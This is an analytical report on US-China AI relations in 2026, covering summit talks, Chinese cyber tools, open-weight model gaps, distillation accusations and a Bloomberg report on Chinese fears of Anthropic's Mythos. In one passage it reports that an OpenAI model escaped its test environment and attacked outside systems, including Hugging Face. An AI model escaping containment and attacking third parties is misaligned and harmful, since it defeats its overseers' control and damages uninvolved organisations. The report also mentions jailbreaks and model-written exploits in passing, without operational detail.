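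On April 24, the same day Guo rejected the theft accusations, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the summit agenda, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. In early May, the Wall Street Journal reported plans for recurring talks, with Bessent leading the American side. The talks might cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. When a reporter asked on May 7 who would lead for China, the Foreign Ministry said it had "no information available at this time."

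On May 10, a US official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting "to open up a conversation" about a possible channel, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. The official said the channel's form was still undecided. The next day, the Los Angeles Times reported that the two governments had already held quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. Officials told the paper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted those discussions.

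It is unclear which side wanted the talks more. Sheehan, who claimed no inside information, thought Washington was pushing the subject. But a source briefed on China's approaches told Reuters that Beijing had proposed a formal mechanism under Bessent and Liao Min, a vice finance minister. Perhaps Washington raised the topic and Beijing suggested a format. Reuters pointed out that this format had a problem, since neither the US Treasury nor China's finance ministry specialises in AI.

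In the same Republic World article, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI suggested a no-blame hotline on which either government could flag a suspected AI-driven incident. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, described one situation where such a line might help: one country mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A government that could ask about the incident without making an accusation might avoid retaliating by mistake.

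The two countries already have a military hotline, but American officials have complained that China often does not answer it. Sheehan had "very low expectations" of any arrangement that relied on the two sides promptly calling each other when something went wrong.

### What the summit produced

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists new boards of trade and investment, an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI.

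The American account of the AI discussions comes from television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models." Trump was vaguer on Fox News. He confirmed that he and Xi had discussed AI and said he wanted some guardrails, but thought it was hard to put them up while the two countries were competing.

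China gave its account on May 19, when Guo announced that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance. Xinhua's report of his answer contains nothing about a protocol or non-state actors.

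Both governments confirmed that they would talk, but neither published an agenda or a date, or named the lead agencies and participants. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm this. In mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander still described the first meeting as a future event. They also reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. His presence would give the talks political weight, but it would not solve the problem of the Geneva talks unless technical experts came too.

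Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors had a diplomatic advantage. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes that this emphasis moved the conversation from military and intelligence rivalry to a threat both governments could oppose. But it also left out much of what worried Beijing. Lee describes a fear of what American companies might build and withhold, which keeping models away from criminals would not address. Sheehan argued on ChinaTalk that when Chinese officials feel under siege, they usually have the United States in mind, not foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed in part, because he thought the Party had become fixated on hostile forces of many kinds.

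### Whether the talks were worth holding

Supporters of talks expected China to have models like Mythos soon. According to Geopolitechs, Amodei estimated that the best Chinese systems were six to twelve months behind Mythos. Since most Chinese labs release open-weight models, criminals anywhere could then download models with similar skills. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, add that a disaster in China would affect other countries, citing a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese manufacturing could affect the world as the Covid pandemic did.

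Their proposal was modest. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wanted the two governments to compare methods for testing models, such as how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. The governments would not share specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Sheehan saw a direct benefit for Americans, because Chinese labs test far less for extreme risks than American ones. But Sheehan acknowledged that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a lab build it.

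Opponents of the talks cited past dealings with China. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official at the Atlantic Council, told Axios that China had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind, and gave China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. In the Senate, according to Semafor, Republican James Lankford backed the talks and Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal expected them to lead to intellectual property theft.

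Beijing may have wanted access to Mythos and chips. It had raised the issue of export controls at Geneva, and a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos weeks before the summit. Some Americans were willing to consider access. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggested in DigiChina that Washington consider bringing China under "a protective umbrella" for defensive uses, but also called access to American models "politically radioactive".

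The evidence on chips is mixed. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced but not top-end AI chip, to around ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. Trump said China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own. Fudan University also blames American conditions, including a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing did want relief from other controls, and had protested against the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment. One analyst told Reuters the summit was a crucial chance to get Washington to stop the bill. Chinese leaders therefore had reasons to bring technology controls into any AI talks, but they were not willing to accept just any terms for American chips.

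Many Chinese analysts distrusted the talks too, and Geopolitechs reported their objections. Some worried that joint testing would let American intelligence study Chinese labs, or that Congress would undo whatever the White House agreed. Others thought a two-country arrangement would undercut China's support for the United Nations as the place to govern AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods, but warned that China would not let the United States alone define the rules. Sullivan had met the same suspicion while negotiating for the United States, and told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

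The fear of a bad bargain is the weaker objection, because the leading proposals for narrow talks ruled one out. Singer rejected any deal of "chips for safety", noting that Washington had turned one down in 2024. The statement on nuclear weapons still followed that year. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, also supported talks on AI safety as long as they left the controls alone. Hart's complaint is harder to answer, since any useful technical exchange gives the other side some information. Hart still favoured engagement, and proposed judging Beijing's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts.

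## China builds cyber models of its own and campaigns for open AI, June and July 2026

On June 24, 2026, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the large Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, told a cybersecurity conference in Beijing that China needed a Mythos of its own. Trump had left the city almost six weeks earlier, and the AI talks still had no date. Zhou did not speak for the government, and he had two products to launch. But he made, under his own name, much the same complaint that Bloomberg's unnamed sources would attribute to Chinese officials in August. At meetings in Shanghai and Chengdu in July, the government instead publicly promoted AI that other countries could share.

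### Zhou Hongyi's case for a Chinese Mythos

Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026). He estimated that it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper, so far more people could now launch serious attacks. He thought the Americans had been astute to set up Project Glasswing, but he objected to China's exclusion, which meant that American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even look at the model. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* translates his term for this as "one-sided transparency".

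Zhou reasoned that nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war because each could destroy the other, and he thought the same held in cybersecurity. If one country alone had a tool that could upset the balance between attack and defence, he argued, nothing would stop that country from using it. He concluded that China needed a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

Zhou also cited Washington's June 12 order restricting Fable 5, which he called the "civilian, neutered version of Mythos". The order was still in force when he spoke. In his view, Washington had imposed it because a jailbreak could give the whole world Mythos-level skills and end an American monopoly. A government set on a monopoly would be unlikely to have lifted the order six days later, although Zhou could reply that Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak first.

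Of the two reasons to build a Chinese Mythos, defense and deterrence, defense is the better one. China could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software, whether or not it deterred anyone. The deterrence argument relies on a poor comparison with missiles. A missile still works after the enemy learns about it, but an exploit may not, because the enemy can patch the flaw. A country therefore has trouble proving what it could do in retaliation. The Decoder also notes that China and the United States have accused each other for years of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both had skilled hackers throughout, so if even some of those accusations are true, the ability to hit back has not prevented attacks so far, though it may have discouraged the most destructive ones.

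### What 360 built

The company had been making large claims since the spring. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) covered a study of 360's Vulnerability Discovery Agent by Natto Thoughts, a research group that follows Chinese cybersecurity. By 360's count, the system had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office and in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building AI agents. Gu (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, explains that several specialised agents divide the work of finding flaws, confirming them and building exploit chains. The company did not release the system, and it reported serious flaws to China's national vulnerability database.

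The June launch added two tools, which 360 named after a well-known martial-arts story. Tulongfeng searches for flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence and the response to break-ins. Zhou called Tulongfeng the "Chinese Mythos", but Mythos is a general model that became good at hacking as its other abilities improved, while Tulongfeng combines AI models with automated tools and the knowledge of human security experts.

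360 took this route because the Chinese models available to it were weaker. Zhou put them 20–30% behind the best Western ones, though it is unclear what that percentage measures. He compared Mythos to a top-end chip and said 360 was building a complete machine that could run day and night and make fewer mistakes. This is a sensible way to get more out of a weaker model, but it has limits. On ExploitBench, private tooling had helped one rival model slightly but left it far behind Mythos Preview.

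The evidence for Tulongfeng's abilities is thin. 360 claimed that it had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, which retells a Reuters report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 97% are real flaws awaiting review or false alarms. They could check little of what Anthropic claimed in April either, but the British government soon tested Mythos Preview. Nobody has published a comparable test of Tulongfeng.

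One of 360's earlier claims also looks doubtful. SecurityWeek reports that the company took credit for a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, who wrote the Natto Thoughts study, considered 360's abilities significant but below those described for Mythos. He thought Google's Big Sleep was a closer match, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws instead of doing the whole search alone.

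Most Chinese organisations could not use Tulongfeng. Two weeks after the launch, Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) warned in *第一时间解读*, a note from the consulting firm Gartner, that 360 had opened it only to an elite group of domestic partners. Technology chiefs at other companies in China faced a "double exclusion" from both the American and the Chinese tool. The analysts advised them to patch faster and to plan for isolating their local systems. Zhou had complained when Anthropic restricted access in the same way, though limiting early access to such a tool makes sense for the same reasons in either country.

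### Universities, alliances and Z.ai

Several other announcements came in the same week as Zhou's speech. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a training alliance of eight universities, Huawei, Alibaba and the security firm QiAnXin, led by Xidian University, which is known for electronics. The partners also opened the Qinling range, a test site for simulated network warfare and drills. Separately, technology firms and state-backed bodies started an initiative called Rock Shield to help Chinese software products work together.

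A Xidian team under Professor Shen Yulong released XuanZhi, a model that is supposed to help with cryptography research, set up defences automatically and help engineers close security gaps. Its reported uses do not include finding zero-day vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, so they do not make it a Chinese Mythos. ChinaTechNews presents all this as a synchronised national push but gives no test results for any of it. A training alliance will take years to produce many graduates, so it could do little about Mythos in 2026.

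The more serious Chinese competitor came from Z.ai, an AI lab that makes general models. Its founder, Tsinghua University professor Jie Tang, predicted around the time of Zhou's speech that China would have a Mythos-class model before the first quarter of 2027. In August, Z.ai claimed that its new model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Mythos 5 in cyber defence. The lab delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's activity. A researcher at Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

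Outsiders have demonstrated GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities, which they have not done for 360's tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 29 report by researchers that the model had written working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An attack needed only one click from the victim. Working from fixes is easier than discovering a zero-day, but this is a practical attack on software that millions of people use.

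### What China offered other countries

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's main annual AI event, took place in Shanghai from July 17 to 20 alongside a government meeting on AI governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of its results. Xi Jinping promoted China's commitment to AI access in a speech, and a Reuters headline cited in the paper described him as pitching China as "leader of new global AI order".

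The main result was an agreement, signed by 29 countries, to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the 2025 conference, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. China's state planning agency also published a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and security. Earlier in July, at a United Nations event in Geneva, a Chinese research academy had invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing AI models.

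Many governments want this kind of help. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building, or help to develop skills and infrastructure, first. Most other groups put safety first. A UN scientific panel also reported that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Countries with almost no such computing power have a reason to accept help from whoever offers it.

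The United States was also recruiting other countries. In late June it signed a joint statement on AI with 34 of them at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. More countries signed that statement than signed the agreement in Shanghai to found an organisation, though a joint statement commits them to less.

The forum in Chengdu on July 24, which China hosted as APEC's chair for 2026, produced milder language. In the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), APEC's members encouraged one another to support open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment," on the condition that this should respect security, data protection and intellectual property rights. They also praised market-oriented policies and promised to share training and expertise. China got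 a favourable mention of open models into a statement by a group that includes its main rival, the United States. But the statement is not binding, and its condition on intellectual property leaves room for Washington's complaints about distillation.

The "open source" models that Chinese labs release are also more accurately called open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without it, users cannot rebuild a model from scratch or check it completely.

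That may be enough for a foreign government. Washington's June order had just shown customers abroad that they could lose access to an American closed model overnight. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model avoids that risk and does not have to send its data to a foreign company. The offer is less useful to countries without data centres. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so a country would have to buy a lot of expensive hardware to run it or rent the hardware from someone else.

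### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before the Shanghai conference opened and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and the largest open-weight model so far. Its success soon led to talk in the US of sanctions over alleged distillation.

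The claim that K3 rivalled the best American models began with Moonshot's own tests on 35 published benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It beat Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic then sold to the public, on 12, and lost to it more often than it won. These counts probably overstate K3's strength, because Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish.

Outside rankings supported a slightly weaker claim. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, adds that K3 came second on an index by the testing company Vals AI and first in a ranking of code for web pages. Lambert thought no open model had been so close to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. In his view, DeepSeek had been very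 quick to copy a new idea, reasoning models, while Moonshot had improved everything at once with far less money and computing power than its American rivals.

So K3 was close to the best American models in general use and ahead of them at a few things. None of these outside rankings measured hacking ability, so officials in Beijing could not use them to judge whether China had anything like Mythos.

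Other Chinese labs released or previewed large models in the same weeks. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology, lists Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, previewed on July 19, and DeepSeek V4, which was due to leave preview in mid-July. In April, when V4's preview began, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave its Pro version 52 points, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the leader at the time.

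Low prices helped these models spread. In British government tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described this as a threat to American labs, because businesses that can do most of their work with cheaper models they control have less reason to pay for the best ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at prices based on the assumption that customers would keep paying.

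### How far behind the Chinese models were

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a fair proxy because Chinese labs make the leading open-weight models and American companies make the leading closed ones, but it leaves out unreleased models from both countries. The basic method is to find when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score.

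*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. It counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on November 4, and the model scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the gap was 64 days. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 no open-weight model had scored higher than K3.1 Pro, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

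Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of its index that combines many tests into one score. On October 16 the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That was between mid-March and mid-April, either just before or just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The result also puts GLM-5.3 behind the best closed models of June, when Mythos 5 came out, so it doesn't support Z.ai's claim to have matched Mythos 5.

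The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a similar estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attack "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warned that the estimate did not show whether open models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

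| Date in 2026 | Source | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29 | Epoch AI | Overall, average since January | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| October 16 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 3 | Raschka | Overall | 93 days |

Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not out in October, and any such gap grows daily until a new open-weight model shrinks it. The choice of closed models also matters, because Raschka counted only those the public could use, which excludes every version of Mythos.

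Chinese models also seem to be further behind at hacking than at other things. Epoch AI's two figures suggest this, and Kimi K3.1 Pro allows a more direct comparison. Overall, Kimi matched a closed model that was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out. In hacking, it matched Claude Mythos 5, which was about five months old. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest network that AISI tried.

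The choice of tests can also change the answer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Labs can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so these tests may understate the gap.

Even so, the December result means Tang's forecast came true on at least one measure, weeks before its deadline. Anyone can now download a model that attacks simulated networks about as well as the version of Mythos that was current when Bloomberg published its report. Chinese officials had no such model available in August, when they were reportedly worrying about Mythos.

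## The Bloomberg report of August 4, 2026

Bloomberg took most of the news in "China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi" from people it described only as "familiar with the matter." They asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive, according to the opening paragraphs reproduced in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. A Chinese scholar and a White House spokeswoman commented under their own names. Bloomberg drew the rest from public statements or added it as background. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a long retelling in Ukrainian, attributes the main claims as follows:

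| Claim | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| Officials in Beijing worry about the hacking abilities of Mythos and other American frontier models, which they think could serve as offensive weapons | Unnamed people |
| The officials question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes | Unnamed people |
| China wants a fairly warm atmosphere before Xi's visit and a "win-win" approach to the AI talks expected beforehand | Unnamed people |
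| Beijing is not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers | Unnamed people |
| Officials are drafting responses in case Washington acts against Chinese AI companies | Unnamed people |
| The worry about Anthropic is part of a wider concern about American AI companies | Wu Xinbo of Fudan University |
| The US administration is redoubling its efforts to widen America's lead | Liz Huston, White House spokeswoman |
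| Chinese sanctions would probably have little immediate commercial effect on Anthropic | Bloomberg's own analysis |
| Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of China's own models | Bloomberg, without a stated source |

### The fear and the complaint

The officials feared what someone could do with Mythos, but Bloomberg's sources did not allege that the United States had used it against China or planned to. The officials also feared other American companies' models, so the reported concern was broader than the headline.

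The complaint about access is harder to interpret, because "normal purposes" could mean either everyday work or searching Chinese networks for flaws. If the officials meant everyday work, they were objecting to Anthropic's ban on China for all its models, since an American who wanted help with everyday programming that summer would have used Fable 5, not Mythos. If they meant searching for flaws, they were objecting to their exclusion from Project Glasswing. This second complaint is stronger, and IDC's analysts had already made it in April.

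Beijing may not object to restricted access in principle. In late July, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, proposed tiered access to future AI models, based on how powerful and risky each one was. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable and Mythos. The account often signals official thinking, so officials may have minded mainly that Anthropic excluded them for being Chinese, though this is an inference from one post.

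Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan's Center for American Studies in Shanghai, found the worry about Anthropic understandable because American AI companies can collect their customers' data and share it with the US government or military. This is a different danger from the one the unnamed sources described. Anthropic can collect little data from a country it refuses to serve, but a model that is good at hacking can threaten people who have never used it. Wu's comment is therefore good evidence of general distrust but weak evidence of a specific fear of Mythos. Anthropic made a similar argument for shutting out Chinese-owned companies, saying that their government could make them hand over data.

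### The July quarrel over stolen technology

The drafted responses concerned a dispute that had begun two weeks earlier. On July 21, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen American technology. If it found any, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Bessent only threatened sanctions in July, though InternetUA's retelling says he imposed them.

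One law he could have used is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The government first used it in February 2026, according to *What Every Multinational Should Know About*, a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The law may not cover distillation, because a lab that distils a model collects the answers the model gives its customers, and a company might struggle to show that those answers are trade secrets.

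The next day, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) notes that K3 had set off a fall in American technology shares the week before. *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used such machines in Thailand, probably for training.

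Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which has included the telecoms company Huawei since 2019. A listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services. Two more senior officials, including US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, made similar accusations of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which he said plays "a vital role" in open innovation.

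Moonshot denied the charge and attributed K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture. The dates partly support this denial. Washington's June order left Moonshot less than three weeks of possible access to Fable 5 before it announced K3. That is very little time to build a large model around another model's answers, though it might be enough to improve a nearly finished one.

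China's Commerce Ministry made a similar argument in a July 27 statement, translated by CSET, citing the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt the accusations. The ministry also claimed that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. It promised to take all necessary measures against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests, and also asked for more dialogue on AI.

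A week before Bloomberg's article, the ministry had already said that China would respond if Washington acted and that it still wanted to talk. The article's unnamed sources said much the same about retaliation, but added that officials were working on specific options and described what those might be.

Bloomberg also quoted Trump, but his remark was about regulating American AI developers and did not address Chinese fears of Mythos. According to *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026), a reporter asked him on July 29 about controls on AI after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) adds that the model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump replied that he was considering controls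 but that "we have to be careful in both ways," because he did not want restrictions to put American companies behind China.

The OpenAI incident may have mattered more to Beijing than Trump's answer did. An American model had attacked outside systems during a test, which gives even people who trust Washington's intentions a reason to worry about frontier models.

Huston's reply cannot have been reassuring either. *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that she said the administration was committed to innovation in order to expand America's lead over the rest of the world. As reported, her reply did not address offensive use or Chinese access.

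### Why a listing would cost Anthropic little

The unnamed sources said China might respond by imposing sanctions or by adding American AI companies to one of its restricted-entity lists, which limit or ban trade and investment with listed foreign firms. Bloomberg did not specify which list.

The best-known candidate is the unreliable entity list. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry added 14 organisations to it, most of them based in the United States, according to the South China Morning Post. The listing banned them from trade and investment in China. It also prohibited people and organisations in China from doing business or cooperating with them, particularly by sharing data.

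Anthropic does not operate in China, so it has no sales there to lose. Its terms already forbid most of what such a listing would prohibit. The listing might help Anthropic enforce its ban, because Chinese programmers who use Claude through workarounds would then be breaking their government's rules as well as Anthropic's. It would probably hurt those programmers more than the company.

China could also stop Chinese suppliers from selling certain goods to a listed company, as it did with 10 US firms on June 22 (*China slaps export controls on 10 US firms*, China Daily, 2026). Bloomberg cited this episode as a precedent. The controls followed the Pentagon's decision to put Alibaba and the carmaker BYD on a list of firms it accuses of supporting China's military. The targets included two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which may need Chinese materials or equipment. Anthropic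 sells software, so such controls would affect it only indirectly, through the companies that make its computing hardware.

*China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that Beijing might have wanted to avoid a serious escalation with its June measures. They targeted defence, where the two countries already traded very little, and rare-earth producers that were trying to become independent of Chinese supplies. The Next Web instead placed the measures in a pattern of "hitting back where it hurts." Arnold & Porter's reading is more convincing because it explains the choice of targets. By the same logic, Anthropic would be an attractive company to list, since Beijing could show its anger publicly without disrupting much trade.

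Beijing had more damaging options. It could list a company such as Microsoft, which does business in China. SiliconANGLE also cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would hurt the American startups that rely on those models, but they would also undermine China's campaign to share AI with the world. Beijing also could not take back weights already downloaded.

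In October, Washington sanctioned five Chinese firms connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, and ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's Commerce Ministry again promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), but did not specify any, as the Associated Press noted in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). This is only a partial test of what Bloomberg's sources described, because the sanctions were over Google's secrets and neither U.S. step was the punishment for distillation that Bessent had threatened.

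### What the anonymous sources can establish

The phrase "people familiar with the matter" means that more than one person spoke to Bloomberg, and that its journalists believed these sources were in a position to know. The sources could have been officials, advisers, company executives or foreign diplomats, and they may have sat in the relevant meetings or only heard about them afterwards.

Bloomberg did not say which agencies were involved, how many officials were worried or how senior they were. Chinese officials had seemed divided over Mythos in the spring, as Sheehan told ChinaTalk, so Bloomberg's sources could have described one ministry accurately and still given a misleading impression of the whole government. The Commerce Ministry runs export controls, so it is a natural guess for the agency drafting countermeasures, but a different agency would probably judge the danger from hacking.

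Bloomberg also did not report any alleged use of Mythos to attack a Chinese target. Its article is therefore evidence of what some officials feared, but not evidence that they were right.

Mythos may also have been less urgent for Beijing than the headline suggests. While preparing for the summit, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions in a call with Bessent and Greer. According to InternetUA, neither government's summary of the call mentioned AI. But the two sides may have been saving the subject for the separate AI talks.

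Other reporting offers good support for the basic claim that China is worried about Mythos. In May, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported concerns that bad actors could use Mythos to break into Chinese software and financial systems while China lacked access to it. Zhou Hongyi of 360 publicly complained about that lack of access in June. *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg story syndicated in Deccan Chronicle, reported that Yuyuantantian openly accused Anthropic of bad behaviour at the end of August. The story also repeated Bloomberg's August 4 findings, but this does not independently confirm them.

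The claim that the anxiety was growing has less support. Bloomberg made it in its opening sentence without giving an earlier point of comparison. The claim is plausible because Beijing had started out sceptical of Mythos in April, but its view could have changed by May.

The sources' motives can only be inferred. Beijing had the most obvious reason to want the story out. A negotiator would want Washington to hear something close to this message, that Beijing was worried, would not strike first, had responses ready and wanted a pleasant summit. A leak could deliver it without the offence of a public threat, and Beijing could disown it later. The leak might also make Washington hesitate before sanctioning Moonshot, and it raised access to American models as a subject for negotiation before the AI talks.

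Both governments were also adding pressure in other areas. Browne (2026), in *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities*, describes new American restrictions on Chinese robots and Beijing's vow to retaliate, and notes that Bessent called this approach "escalate to de-escalate." A government that announces measures before a summit can later withdraw them as concessions.

Some Americans also stood to gain from the story. Supporters of strict controls could cite Chinese fear as proof that the American lead was worth protecting. Companies that relied on cheap Chinese models could argue against sanctions by pointing to the threatened retaliation. The story also helped Anthropic, because a rival government's fear made the company's claims about Mythos more believable. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Anthropic had a part in the story.

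A leak that serves its source's interests can still be true, but the possible motives are a reason to trust some of its claims more than others. A threat of retaliation is easy to make and can work even if nobody has drafted a plan. Governments are usually slower to admit that they feel vulnerable, so the reported fear deserves somewhat more trust than the reported countermeasures. The difference is modest because fear of Mythos also strengthened China's case for access to it.

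## Could Mythos be used against China?

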